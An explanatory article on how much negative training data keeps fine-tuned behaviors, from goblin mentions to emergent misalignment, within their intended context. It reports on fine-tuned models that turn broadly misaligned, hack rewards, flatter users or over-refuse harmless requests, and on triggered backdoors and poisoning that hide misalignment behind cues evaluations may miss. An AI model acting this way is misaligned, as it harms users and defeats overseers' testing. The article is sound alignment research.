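# How Much Negative Data It Takes to Keep a Trained Behavior in Its Intended Context

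## What it means to contain a trained behavior

Fine-tuning trains a working language model further, usually on a few thousand examples, to give it a new skill, style or rule. Developers often want the new behavior only in some situations. For example, they may want a playful tone under only one personality setting, or refusals of dangerous requests but not harmless ones. The trained behavior frequently appears in other situations too. One remedy is negative data, meaning training examples that show the model behaving differently outside the intended situations. The practical questions are how many of these examples are needed and which kinds work best.

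A good first example is ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces to Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. When users chose Nerdy, the model got a system prompt (standing instructions that it receives before the user's message) to be a playful, unpretentious mentor. OpenAI had trained this personality with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal scores them. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward for Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with creature words, which nobody had intended.

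ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew outside the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only under that prompt. OpenAI found that over the course of training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The habit still looks mostly contained if we compare how often the word appears. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, which makes the word about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The other third of the mentions came from responses without Nerdy, though some of these were presumably legitimate, such as those in fantasy games.

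The behavior also spread through later training. OpenAI reused model-written answers as data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. A search of that data for GPT-5.5 turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and barred talk of creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. These fixes remove the source of the habit or suppress it during use, and none of them is negative data. Using negative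 data would have meant adding conversations without the Nerdy prompt, answered without goblins, while the Nerdy training continued. That approach is attractive when developers want to keep a behavior in its intended context, but there was little need to keep the goblins at all.

### Positive examples, near misses and generic negatives

The *intended context* is the set of prompts in which the developer wants the behavior. A topic, system prompt, persona or *trigger* (a specific cue such as a code word or a date) can mark this context. A *positive example* is a training example that shows the behavior in the intended context. A *negative example*, or counterexample, is a training example from outside that context in which the model's response does not show the behavior. *Leakage* is the behavior appearing outside its intended context.

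Negative examples differ in how closely they resemble the positives. *CTCC* (2025) trains a fingerprint into a language model, which is a secret response that lets the model's owner recognize a stolen copy. The trigger is a contradiction between two of the user's messages. In a positive example, the user says that they don't like drinking water and later says that they drank three bottles of it today, and the model gives the secret response. A *near miss* keeps the first message but follows it with something consistent, such as that the user had only juice all day. A *generic negative* is any ordinary conversation, such as one about train times. In both kinds of negative example, the model replies normally.

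Generic negatives and near misses rule out different mistakes. A model could tell the water contradiction from a chat about trains by the topic alone, or by the presence of a complaint, so a model trained on a thousand chats about trains could still learn many wrong rules. A near miss has the same topic and opening message as the positive example, so the contradiction is nearly the only difference the model can use. But near misses cover a very small part of what people type into a chatbot, much less than generic negatives do.

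### The training objective

With both kinds of example in the data, training minimizes a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta) = L_P(\theta) + \lambda \, L_N(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. $L_P$ is the average loss on the positive examples, where the loss is usually the negative log probability the model gives to the desired response, and $L_N$ is the average loss on the negatives. The weight λ makes a drop in $L_N$ count λ times as much as an equal drop in $L_P$, so the negatives have no influence at λ = 0 and the two losses count equally at λ = 1.

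Ordinary fine-tuning on positive examples alone has no second term in its objective. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that this puts no constraint on what the model does under any other prompt. Its behavior under those prompts is a side effect of the training.

In principle, a flexible enough model can satisfy both terms completely because they apply to different prompts, and training then reaches the same end point for any positive λ. But real fine-tuning runs are short, and the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes goblins more likely under one system prompt tends to make them more likely under others, and λ sets how strongly the negatives counteract this.

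Most developers never write down a λ. They put all the examples in one pile and average the loss over the pile. With $n_P$ positives and $n_N$ negatives, that gives

$$L(\theta) = \frac{n_P}{n_P+n_N}\,L_P(\theta) + \frac{n_N}{n_P+n_N}\,L_N(\theta)$$

which is the first formula with λ = $n_N/n_P$, apart from a constant factor. So adding negatives to the pile changes their number, their share of the data and their weight in the loss all at once, and it is easy to credit the wrong one.

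Suppose a developer has 1,000 positives and 100 negatives. The negatives make up 9% of the data and have an implicit weight of 0.1 relative to the positives. Including each negative ten times raises their share to 50% and their weight to 1, but the model still sees only 100 different negatives. Writing 900 new negatives has the same effect on share and weight, but gives the model 1,000 different ones. A paper that reported only "half negatives" would describe the two datasets identically. If the copied set worked as well as the new one, the added weight was enough, and if it worked worse, variety mattered. Percentages also need a stated base, because 1,000 negatives added to 1,000 positives are 100% of the positives but 50% of the mixture.

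Some experiments set the number, ratio and weight of negatives separately. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught models new facts while keeping their answers to 9,600 general instructions, which serve as generic negatives, close to the originals. The ratio of negatives to positives was one to one, and the weight on the negatives was 0.25 in the main experiments. The tuning runs also tried weights of 0, 1 and 4. At weight 0, half of the examples can be negatives and the result is still identical to training without any, so the share of negatives alone is uninformative.

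Response length can also affect how much weight the negatives carry in training. In that study, the new-fact answers averaged about 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the negatives, which were the original models' answers to general instructions, averaged about 340. With equal numbers of each, the negatives would make up roughly nine tenths of the text. Shi and colleagues averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so the long answers did not outweigh the short ones. Averaging over all tokens instead would give the negatives far more weight than the one-to-one ratio suggests.

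In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between changing the training method and changing the data. They change the method by adding a penalty, with its own coefficient, for drifting from the original model, and they change the data by mixing in ordinary examples at fractions from 1% to 50%.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the number of planted documents, not their share of the training data, predicted whether models learned a behavior. The researchers planted 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference, but the behavior took hold about equally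 well in both. The documents were positive examples, so the result may not hold for negative ones.

### Measuring containment

Zhao and colleagues measure containment with a quantity they call narrowness. They test the fine-tuned model in its training context and in $K$ other contexts, and leave out any context that explicitly asks for the behavior. If $B_{\text{train}}$ is the rate of the behavior in the training context and $B_k$ the rate in the $k$-th other context, then

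$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} B_k$$

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." It then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its responses under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under other prompts, so its narrowness was 56.0 − 39.4 = 16.6 percentage points. A model that mentioned goblins in 16.6% of its responses under the training prompt and never under the others would have the same narrowness, even though it had barely learned the behavior and didn't leak at all, while Qwen3-4B learned it and leaked badly. A narrowness score therefore means little without the rate in the training context.

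Narrowness can also rise while leakage gets worse. If a behavior grows tenfold everywhere, from 1% to 10% in its intended context and from 0.01% to 0.1% outside it, narrowness rises from about 1 point to about 10, even though ten times as many people outside the context encounter the behavior. OpenAI saw roughly this pattern with its goblins. The average over other contexts can also hide a high rate in one of them. An average of 4% may mean 4% in every context, or 40% in one context out of ten and 0% in the rest.

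For behaviors with a trigger, researchers more often count misfires. In *CTCC*, the *false activation rate* is the share of prompts without the true trigger that still produce the triggered behavior. The test set mixes ordinary conversations with near misses, and examples from the training data with new ones. Both choices can make the rate misleadingly low, since a model should be least likely to misfire on ordinary conversations and familiar examples.

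Souly and colleagues measure the two groups separately. *Clean accuracy* is the share of prompts with no trigger on which the model behaves normally, and *near-trigger accuracy* is the same share for prompts that contain a similar-looking but different trigger. If a test set has 900 ordinary prompts and 100 with a near trigger, and a model misfires on half of the near triggers and on nothing else, the pooled false activation rate is a seemingly tolerable 5%. Clean accuracy is 100%, but near-trigger accuracy is only 50%, so the model has learned something like the trigger rather than the trigger itself.

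When the trained behavior is refusing harmful requests, leakage is called *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless ones. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. The near misses are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Evaluations also need to measure the refusal rate on harmful requests, because a model that never refuses anything has an over-refusal rate of zero.

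### Warnings do not make a negative example

"Negative example" can also mean an example of what not to do, labeled as such. In supervised fine-tuning, this is different from a negative example used to contain a behavior. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on insecure code, either presented as correct or surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE." The model trained without warnings wrote insecure code in 83.3% of its outputs and the model trained with them did so in 76.7%, compared with 16.7% before fine-tuning. Every output from the model trained with warnings also reproduced the warning format.

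This is because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the response text, which here included insecure code. An example that warns about its insecure code is therefore still a positive example. A negative example would pair the same request with secure code.

The reliability of the comparison depends on how many outputs Enkhbayar scored, which the paper does not report. All six reported rates of insecure code are whole thirtieths, which suggests 30 outputs per condition. However, in a different condition, 12% of the outputs leaked the warning format, which is possible with 60 outputs but not with 30. With 60 per condition, 46 of the warned model's outputs and 50 of the unwarned model's would be insecure, and a rough 95% interval for the effect of the warnings would run from a 21-point reduction to an 8-point increase. With 30, the interval would be wider. The results therefore don't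 establish that warnings make no difference. The 60-point rise over the starting model is far too large to be due to chance at either sample size, and is enough to conclude that warnings do not turn bad code into negative data, at least for one 3-billion-parameter model and one kind of code.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the research on containment uses a more serious behavior than goblins. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unflagged security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. Broad harmful behavior that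 appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called *emergent misalignment*. Other narrow training data can also cause it. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusal, since the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), why the harm spreads so far remains contested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

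Framing did make a difference in one control experiment by Betley and colleagues. They trained on the same insecure answers but changed the user's message to ask explicitly for insecure code, for example for teaching purposes, and the model did not show similar broad misalignment. This is compatible with Enkhbayar's result, because Enkhbayar measured whether the model learned to write the code, while Betley and colleagues measured whether the harm spread to other subjects.

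The behavior that leaks in these experiments is also more general than the behavior in the training data, so counting words will not detect it. In the common method, which *Position* (2026) follows, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. An unpleasant answer with an alignment score of 35 therefore counts as no leakage. The method also detects misalignment when the training data contained nothing harmful. After fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned.

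## Why some behaviors spread and others stay put without counterexamples

Positive examples alone cannot show a model where a behavior should stop. Suppose every training example with goblins in the response also has the Nerdy system prompt. "Always mention goblins" and "mention goblins only under Nerdy" then fit the data equally well, and so do rules in between, such as "mention goblins when the tone is playful." Which rule the model learns depends on its state before training and on how training changes it.

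Without negative examples, how far a trained behavior spreads can vary widely. Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its responses under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. In another of their experiments, with three different training prompts, the average rate outside the training prompt was only 0.4%, even though the models had learned the habit slightly better, with a rate of 63.8% under the training prompt.

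### Why the general rule is often easier to learn

One explanation is that a general rule takes less learning than a confined one. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues compared general misalignment with misalignment confined to a narrow subject and found that the general solution was more efficient and more stable. It fit the training data equally well with a smaller change to the parameters, and small disturbances to the parameters did less damage to the fit. Intuitively, a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both to give bad advice and to check whether the question is medical, and nothing in the positive examples penalizes skipping the check.

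Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice several times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training, in the hope that some runs would learn a narrower rule. Such a run would fit the training data at least as well as another but give better-aligned answers to unrelated questions. The largest such gap in alignment shrank steadily as they collected more test answers, as sampling noise does. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that adjusting the learning rate won't contain a behavior when the training data don't restrict it.

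A simple model shows when training would learn the check anyway. Suppose training adjusts two numbers: $s$, which affects every prompt, and $c$, which matters only when a cue is present. Let $a$ be how strongly the cue registers inside the model. The log-odds of the behavior then change by

$$s + a\,c \ \text{ with the cue}, \qquad s \ \text{ without it}.$$

Both numbers start at zero. Every positive example contains the cue, so training only ever pushes up the sum $s + ac$. Gradient descent moves $c$ in proportion to $a$, which keeps $c = as$ throughout. If training raises the log-odds with the cue by $z$ in total, the change without the cue is

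$$s = \frac{z}{1+a^2}.$$

Suppose a behavior starts at 0.1% everywhere and training raises it to 60% with the cue. Without the cue, it then reaches 45% if the cue is faint ($a$ = 0.3), 3.7% if $a$ = 1, and only 0.2% if the cue is strong ($a$ = 3). These results are close to the extremes that Zhao and colleagues saw with goblins, but a real network has far more than two adjustable parts, and the numbers are only illustrative.

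The model also explains the efficiency argument. A fully general rule needs $s = z$, while a fully confined one needs $s = 0$ and $c = z/a$. The general rule is therefore the smaller change when $a$ is below 1 and the larger one when $a$ is above 1. If the only cue is the subject of the question, as in the experiments on financial advice, $a$ may well be small.

### Harmful advice tied to a formatting instruction

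Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on a dataset in which 3% of the examples were harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, marked with a formatting cue, and the other 97% were ordinary examples that served as negatives. The model became broadly misaligned, but only when the cue was present. Either the cue or the negatives could have kept the misalignment from spreading further.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested the same idea with no ordinary examples. Saxena fine-tuned three open models on harmful advice, including 1,247 examples of bad medical advice. Every user message ended with an instruction to respond only within start and end tags, and every harmful response was inside those tags. Saxena then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as world leader, with and without the instruction.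 The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers without the instruction, then with it.

| Harmful advice about | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0 / 22.8 | 0.2 / 13.0 | 1.0 / 12.2 |
| Extreme sports | 2.5 / 25.0 | 1.25 / 8.75 | 2.5 / 26.25 |
| Finance | 16.25 / 40.0 | 13.75 / 21.25 | 6.25 / 32.5 |

With medical advice, misalignment appeared almost only when the cue was present. Baseline models without the cue gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time, so the cue confined the misalignment without making it much rarer. An evaluation that never includes the cue would miss it, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) documents the same danger for several other training methods.

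When Saxena added benign medical examples to the training data, the rate of misaligned answers without the cue was 0.2% to 0.5%. Saxena's conclusion that mixing in benign data plays no role in creating the boundary is too strong. Without benign data, the three models had given about zero, one and four misaligned answers out of 400, so there was almost nothing for negatives to remove. The experiment shows that this cue could confine the misalignment from bad medical advice without negatives. The financial data would be a much better test of whether negatives help, because it produced plenty of leakage.

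Saxena suggests that financial advice leaks more because ideas such as risk and return appear throughout much of a model's general knowledge. This is plausible, but the same could be said of medicine, and Saxena did not measure the overlap. The financial results are also less precise than the medical ones. Saxena describes 400 answers per condition, but every financial and sports rate is a multiple of 1.25%, as it would be with 80 answers. If so, Llama's financial rates represent 11 and 17 misaligned answers, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +19 percentage points. For that model, the cue may not have confined the effect of the financial advice at all. All the training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so full fine-tuning might behave differently.

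The behavior also appeared when the cue was reworded. In a test with Qwen, the original instruction produced 21.8% misaligned answers and two rewordings produced 11.2% and 10.0%. Another Qwen model, trained to give harmful advice when told to start with "it looks like a duck," gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck," a difference well within sampling error. Saxena takes this as evidence that the models respond to the meaning of the cue. But the training data fits both a rule about ducks and a rule about any instruction on how to begin a response, and the test can't distinguish them because all the variants mentioned ducks.

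### Distance from the default persona

Zhao and colleagues propose that the training prompt determines how far a behavior spreads. They argue that a model's *default persona*, the way it behaves with no system prompt, also influences its behavior under every other prompt. For example, they trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, and it accepted 100% of them. When they added a prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the untrained model accepted none. On this account, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes the part that all prompts share, while training under a prompt that evokes a distant persona can change a more local part.

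They measured the distance before any fine-tuning. They placed 10,000 web texts after each system prompt, recorded the model's internal activations at the last input token, and averaged them into one vector per layer, $\mu_\ell(s)$. They did the same with no system prompt to get $\mu_\ell(\varnothing)$. The persona distance of prompt $s$ is then

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \left[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s),\, \mu_\ell(\varnothing)\big)\right]$$

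where $\mathcal{L}$ is a band of middle layers. The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

The main experiment covered 15 system prompts and four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, flattering users about their math answers, and reward hacking (writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). With two base models, that made 120 fine-tuned models. Prompts further from the default persona produced narrower behavior. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's abstract gets the direction backwards by describing this as a correlation with similarity. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may account for some of the effect. Each correlation also rests on just 15 prompts. Zhao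 and colleagues say distance predicts which of several prompts will better contain a behavior, but doesn't give a calibrated estimate of how much will leak.

The kind of behavior matters as well as distance. One training prompt describes a nerdy, playful mentor, much like OpenAI's Nerdy. Without negative examples, the goblin habit trained under this prompt had a narrowness of 61.9 points, while reward hacking had a narrowness of 18.5. The same prompt can keep a verbal habit almost entirely in its intended context and still let a way of approaching problems spread beyond it.

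Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find which part of the prompt the learned behavior depended on. While the fine-tuned model processed a prompt, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model, either over the system prompt or over the *assistant header*, a few fixed tokens that come just before every response. If the behavior became rarer, it had depended on the replaced activations. For narrow goblin models, patching the system prompt removed much of the behavior and patching the header did little. The reverse was true for the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant," which leaked badly. This difference makes sense because the header appears in every conversation, while a particular system prompt appears only in its own context. The patches worked mainly in the middle layers and often removed only part of the effect. In one reward-hacking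 model, patching the header at the layer where it had the most effect lowered the rate from 72% to 46%.

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. The shifts were more alike when the activations for the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before fine-tuning. Activations before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned the answers to different questions would be afterward. Leakage therefore varies between questions, so a low rate on one set does not guarantee a low rate on another.

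### How earlier training widens the spread

Earlier training can make a prompt worse at containing a behavior. Zhao and colleagues trained models on one behavior with no system prompt, then on another under a specific prompt. After unrelated goblin training, the narrowness of flattery fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. The goblin training had also moved the later prompts closer to the default persona.

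The drop was larger when both stages taught the same behavior, partly because goblin mentions outside the training prompt were already at 46.4% after the first stage. The second stage raised them by another 21.6 points, to 68.0%, whereas the same training on a fresh model had left them at 0.4%.

The researchers also changed the distance directly by training the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under the playful mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the distance between the prompt and the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then trained reward hacking under the prompt, its narrowness was −0.1, down from 18.5, which means that the prompt no longer confined the behavior. The narrowness of the goblin behavior fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

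The control runs make the explanation less certain. Training the playful mentor prompt to imitate other characters, such as an amnesiac or an angel, also reduced narrowness, by roughly half for both flattery and reward hacking. Those runs reduced the distance to the default too, so they fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler one, in which any training that makes a prompt less distinctive makes it a weaker cue. When the researchers made one unrelated prompt imitate another, the distance barely changed, but narrowness still fell by 9 points for flattery and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking, though differences of that size may be noise.

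Training history may be one reason goblins spread at OpenAI while a very similar prompt contained them in these experiments. A commercial model goes through many stages of training, much of it presumably without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning and reused model-written answers, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

### Do the results conflict?

At first sight, Saxena's medical results and the results of Zhao and colleagues point in opposite directions. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with an arbitrary cue as the system message. With no negatives, the misalignment leaked widely. But Saxena also tested financial advice on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, and there the two studies largely agree:

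| Cue in the training prompt | Misaligned with cue (%) | Misaligned without (%) | Without, as a share of with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number string (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.1 | 48.8 | 85% |
| Random code string (Zhao and colleagues) | 60.7 | 49.3 | 81% |
| Future date (Zhao and colleagues) | 60.8 | 40.3 | 66% |
| Formatting instruction (Saxena) | 21.25 | 13.75 | 65% |
| Homunculus persona (Zhao and colleagues) | 67.0 | 27.7 | 41% |

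The overall rates differ, as expected with different amounts of training and different test questions, but in all five cases a large part of the misalignment spread outside its intended context. Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing medical advice with financial advice. Why the subject has such a large effect is still unexplained.

The table also shows that a cue can be easy for a person to recognize and still work badly. "The session number is 849172" almost never occurs in ordinary use, yet it was the worst of the five cues. A session number gives the model no reason to answer differently, but telling it that it is a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, does. This fits the idea of persona distance, although Zhao and colleagues don't report the distances of these four cues. Saxena's instruction also had the advantage that the tags were in the responses as well as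 the prompts. Once the model has written an opening tag, that tag can act as a cue for the rest of the response.

Arbitrary cues have given mixed results elsewhere too. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* covers seven training setups, some of which used irrelevant prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." These prompts often kept a trait from spreading, strongly in one setup and moderately in several others, but they had the opposite effect in a setup that taught models to answer in capitalized Spanish. Each data point came from a single training run, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

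That work also found that the prompt's wording has to stay the same during training. When thousands of rewordings of one instruction replaced a single fixed text, traits that had appeared only with the prompt often spread again. A fixed sentence appears in every training example, so it is the easiest thing for the model to attach the behavior to, and varying the wording removes it.

A system prompt that describes the behavior during training can also keep it from spreading. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under four system prompts. Prompts saying that the model's code often has subtle errors or that the model is malicious and evil stopped the broader misalignment from spreading, but a meaningless trigger string and a bland prompt about writing code for users did not. Tan and colleagues argue that describing the behavior makes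 the training responses less surprising, which leaves less for training to change.

In the simple model above, this corresponds to a smaller $z$. Suppose the cue is faint ($a$ = 0.3) but the prompt raises the behavior from 0.1% to 20% before training starts. Training then has much less to add to reach 60%, and the rate without the cue ends up at about 0.5% instead of 45%. So a prompt can keep a behavior from spreading either by being distinctive or by already producing the behavior, and it can do one without the other.

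Tan and colleagues also tested whether training can give a prompt the ability to keep a behavior from spreading. They first taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. They then trained it on capitalized Spanish responses under the prompt "You are Bob." This prompt kept Spanish from spreading about as well as one that explicitly asked for Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the method is not dependable. Still, the result with Bob shows that what a model associates with a prompt can matter more than the prompt's wording.

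A persona in the prompt can make a behavior spread more instead of less. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and tested whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. A system prompt that told the model to admit factual errors reduced the spread of this honesty, while one that described an uncompromisingly honest character increased it. The first prompt accounts for only the behavior in the training data, whereas the second presents that behavior as one instance of a broader trait. An honest assistant is also probably close to the default persona.

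### What this means for the number of negatives

The number of negatives a behavior needs depends on how much leakage they have to remove, which varies with the cue, the subject and the model's history. Saxena's medical models needed about zero negatives to pass the standard questions. For the goblin behavior trained under "You are a helpful assistant," the negatives have to reduce leakage from 39.4% to almost nothing. A study that adds 1,000 negatives and finds no leakage therefore shows little about their effect unless it also trains a model without them.

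The strength of the cue also affects how much correction each negative has to provide. In the simple model, negatives without the cue push $s$ back toward zero, and $c$ then has to grow to $z/a$ to keep the behavior in its intended context. With a faint cue ($a$ = 0.3), $c$ ends up ten times as large as with a strong one ($a$ = 3). Reaching a larger $c$ takes more corrective training, but not necessarily more distinct examples, because a higher weight or more repetition could be enough.

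When the cue already keeps a behavior mostly in its intended context, a few negative examples may be enough to prevent the remaining leakage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) combines prompts that elicit an unwanted behavior with a small clean subset, in which the model shows only the wanted behavior. This reduced leakage even when most of the training examples contained both behaviors.

Changing the training prompt often takes less work than writing negatives, but it is only an option when the developer is free to choose the prompt. If the behavior has to appear under an ordinary assistant prompt, or whenever a user raises a certain subject, there may be no strong cue, and the developer then needs negatives to teach the model where the behavior stops. A cue that worked on one version of a model should be retested on the next, since training in between may have made the model treat the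 cue's prompt more like the default.

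## How many counterexamples it takes to rule out a shortcut

How many negatives a developer needs depends on which wrong rules the model might otherwise learn. In the simplest case, there is only one wrong rule. The training data contain an *intended feature*, which the model should use, and a *shortcut*, which nearly always accompanies it in training but not elsewhere. For example, if nearly all the cows in a set of photos stand on grass, a model can appear to detect cows when it only detects grass. A photo of grass without a cow is a counterexample because the two features predict different labels. It corresponds to a near miss, in which the shortcut is present but the intended context is not.

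Most experiments on this question are several years old. They used game-playing agents or language models far smaller than current ones, and the language models mostly picked a label instead of writing a response. The advantage of these experiments is that the researchers controlled how many counterexamples the model saw and could count its errors exactly.

### The smallest set that singles out a rule

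Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples a helpful teacher needs. Their learner starts with a list of possible rules and crosses out any rule that disagrees with an example. The *teaching dimension* of a list $C$ is the number of examples that is enough to single out any rule on it:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{\tau\in T(c)}|\tau|$$

Here $T(c)$ is the set of all example sequences that eliminate every rule except $c$, and $|\tau|$ is the length of a sequence. We take the minimum because the teacher chooses the best possible examples, and the maximum because the number must be large enough for the hardest rule.

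Suppose a developer wants a model to mention goblins only when three cues occur together: the Nerdy prompt is active, the user asks for a story, and the subject is fantasy. Suppose also that the model could learn any rule that requires some, all or none of these cues. That makes eight rules, from "always mention goblins" to the intended one. Positive examples contain all three cues, so they fit all eight rules and eliminate none. The negatives have to do that:

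| Negative example | Rules it eliminates |
|---|---|
| Fantasy story, no Nerdy prompt | The four that don't require Nerdy |
| Question about a fantasy game, under Nerdy | The four that don't require a story |
| Detective story, under Nerdy | The four that don't require fantasy |
| Question about train times, no Nerdy prompt | Only "always mention goblins" |

Together, the three near misses eliminate every rule except the intended one, and all three are necessary. Without the fantasy story, the model could still learn to mention goblins in any fantasy story, because that rule matches the intended one on all the other examples. By contrast, ten thousand questions about train times would eliminate only one of the eight rules.

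Varied positive examples can reduce the need for near misses. If only the Nerdy prompt should matter, one positive example with the prompt but without a story or fantasy eliminates every rule that requires a story or fantasy. That leaves "always" and the intended rule, and one question about trains, asked without the prompt, is enough to tell them apart.

These numbers are small because the list of rules is short. If the model could learn any rule about which combinations of cues call for goblins, the examples would have to cover all eight combinations, seven of them negative. With ten cues, allowing any rule would raise the number of negatives needed from 10 to 1,023.

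### Chosen and random examples

Developers often sample negatives from existing conversations instead of designing them. Suppose each of the three cues appears independently in 1% of conversations. A particular near miss, with two cues but not the third, then turns up about once in 10,000 conversations. Collecting all three near misses takes about 18,500 sampled conversations on average, whereas a teacher who writes them needs only three.

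Random examples are better suited to the weaker goal of making errors rare in conversations like the sampled ones. A model that mentions goblins in every fantasy story would misfire in only one in 10,000 of those conversations. That may be good enough for a general chatbot, but not for a site where people write fantasy.

The number of random examples needed for this weaker goal depends on the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. Goldman and Kearns show that this dimension can differ greatly from the teaching dimension. Suppose the possible rules are "never mention goblins" and a million others, each of which mentions them for exactly one of a million prompts. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension is 1, so a modest random sample makes errors rare. But teaching "never" with certainty takes all million prompts, because each negative rules out only one exception.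 Negatives therefore can't exclude every hidden exception, and containment has to rely partly on the model being unlikely to learn such strange rules.

Real models favor some rules over others, which can make teaching easier or harder. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, studied a support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Two examples, one on each side, are enough to teach it a cutoff on a line. A learner that only eliminates rules could never identify that cutoff, because infinitely many cutoffs fit between the two examples. But when training penalizes large weights, the penalty acts as a prior preference, and a stronger preference takes more examples to overcome. In one version, teaching the exact weights $\theta^*$ takes $\lceil \lambda\|\theta^*\|^2 \rceil$ examples, where $\lambda$ is the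 strength of the penalty. These examples can be identical, because each copy helps offset the penalty, whereas a learner that only eliminates rules gains nothing from seeing the same example again.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) extends the theory of random examples to random requirements. In its Aligned-PAC framework (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), a requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss. For example, a requirement might be that goblins appear in at most 1% of answers to legal questions. The learner sees some requirements during training and should also satisfy others from the same population. For containment, this distinguishes the number of contexts the negatives cover from the number of examples in each context.

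Their bounds apply to testing a finished model. Suppose a developer wants to know how much worse the model does on the whole population of requirements than on those used in training, where each violation counts as the square of the loss above the threshold. To estimate this gap to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to sample

$$N=\left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

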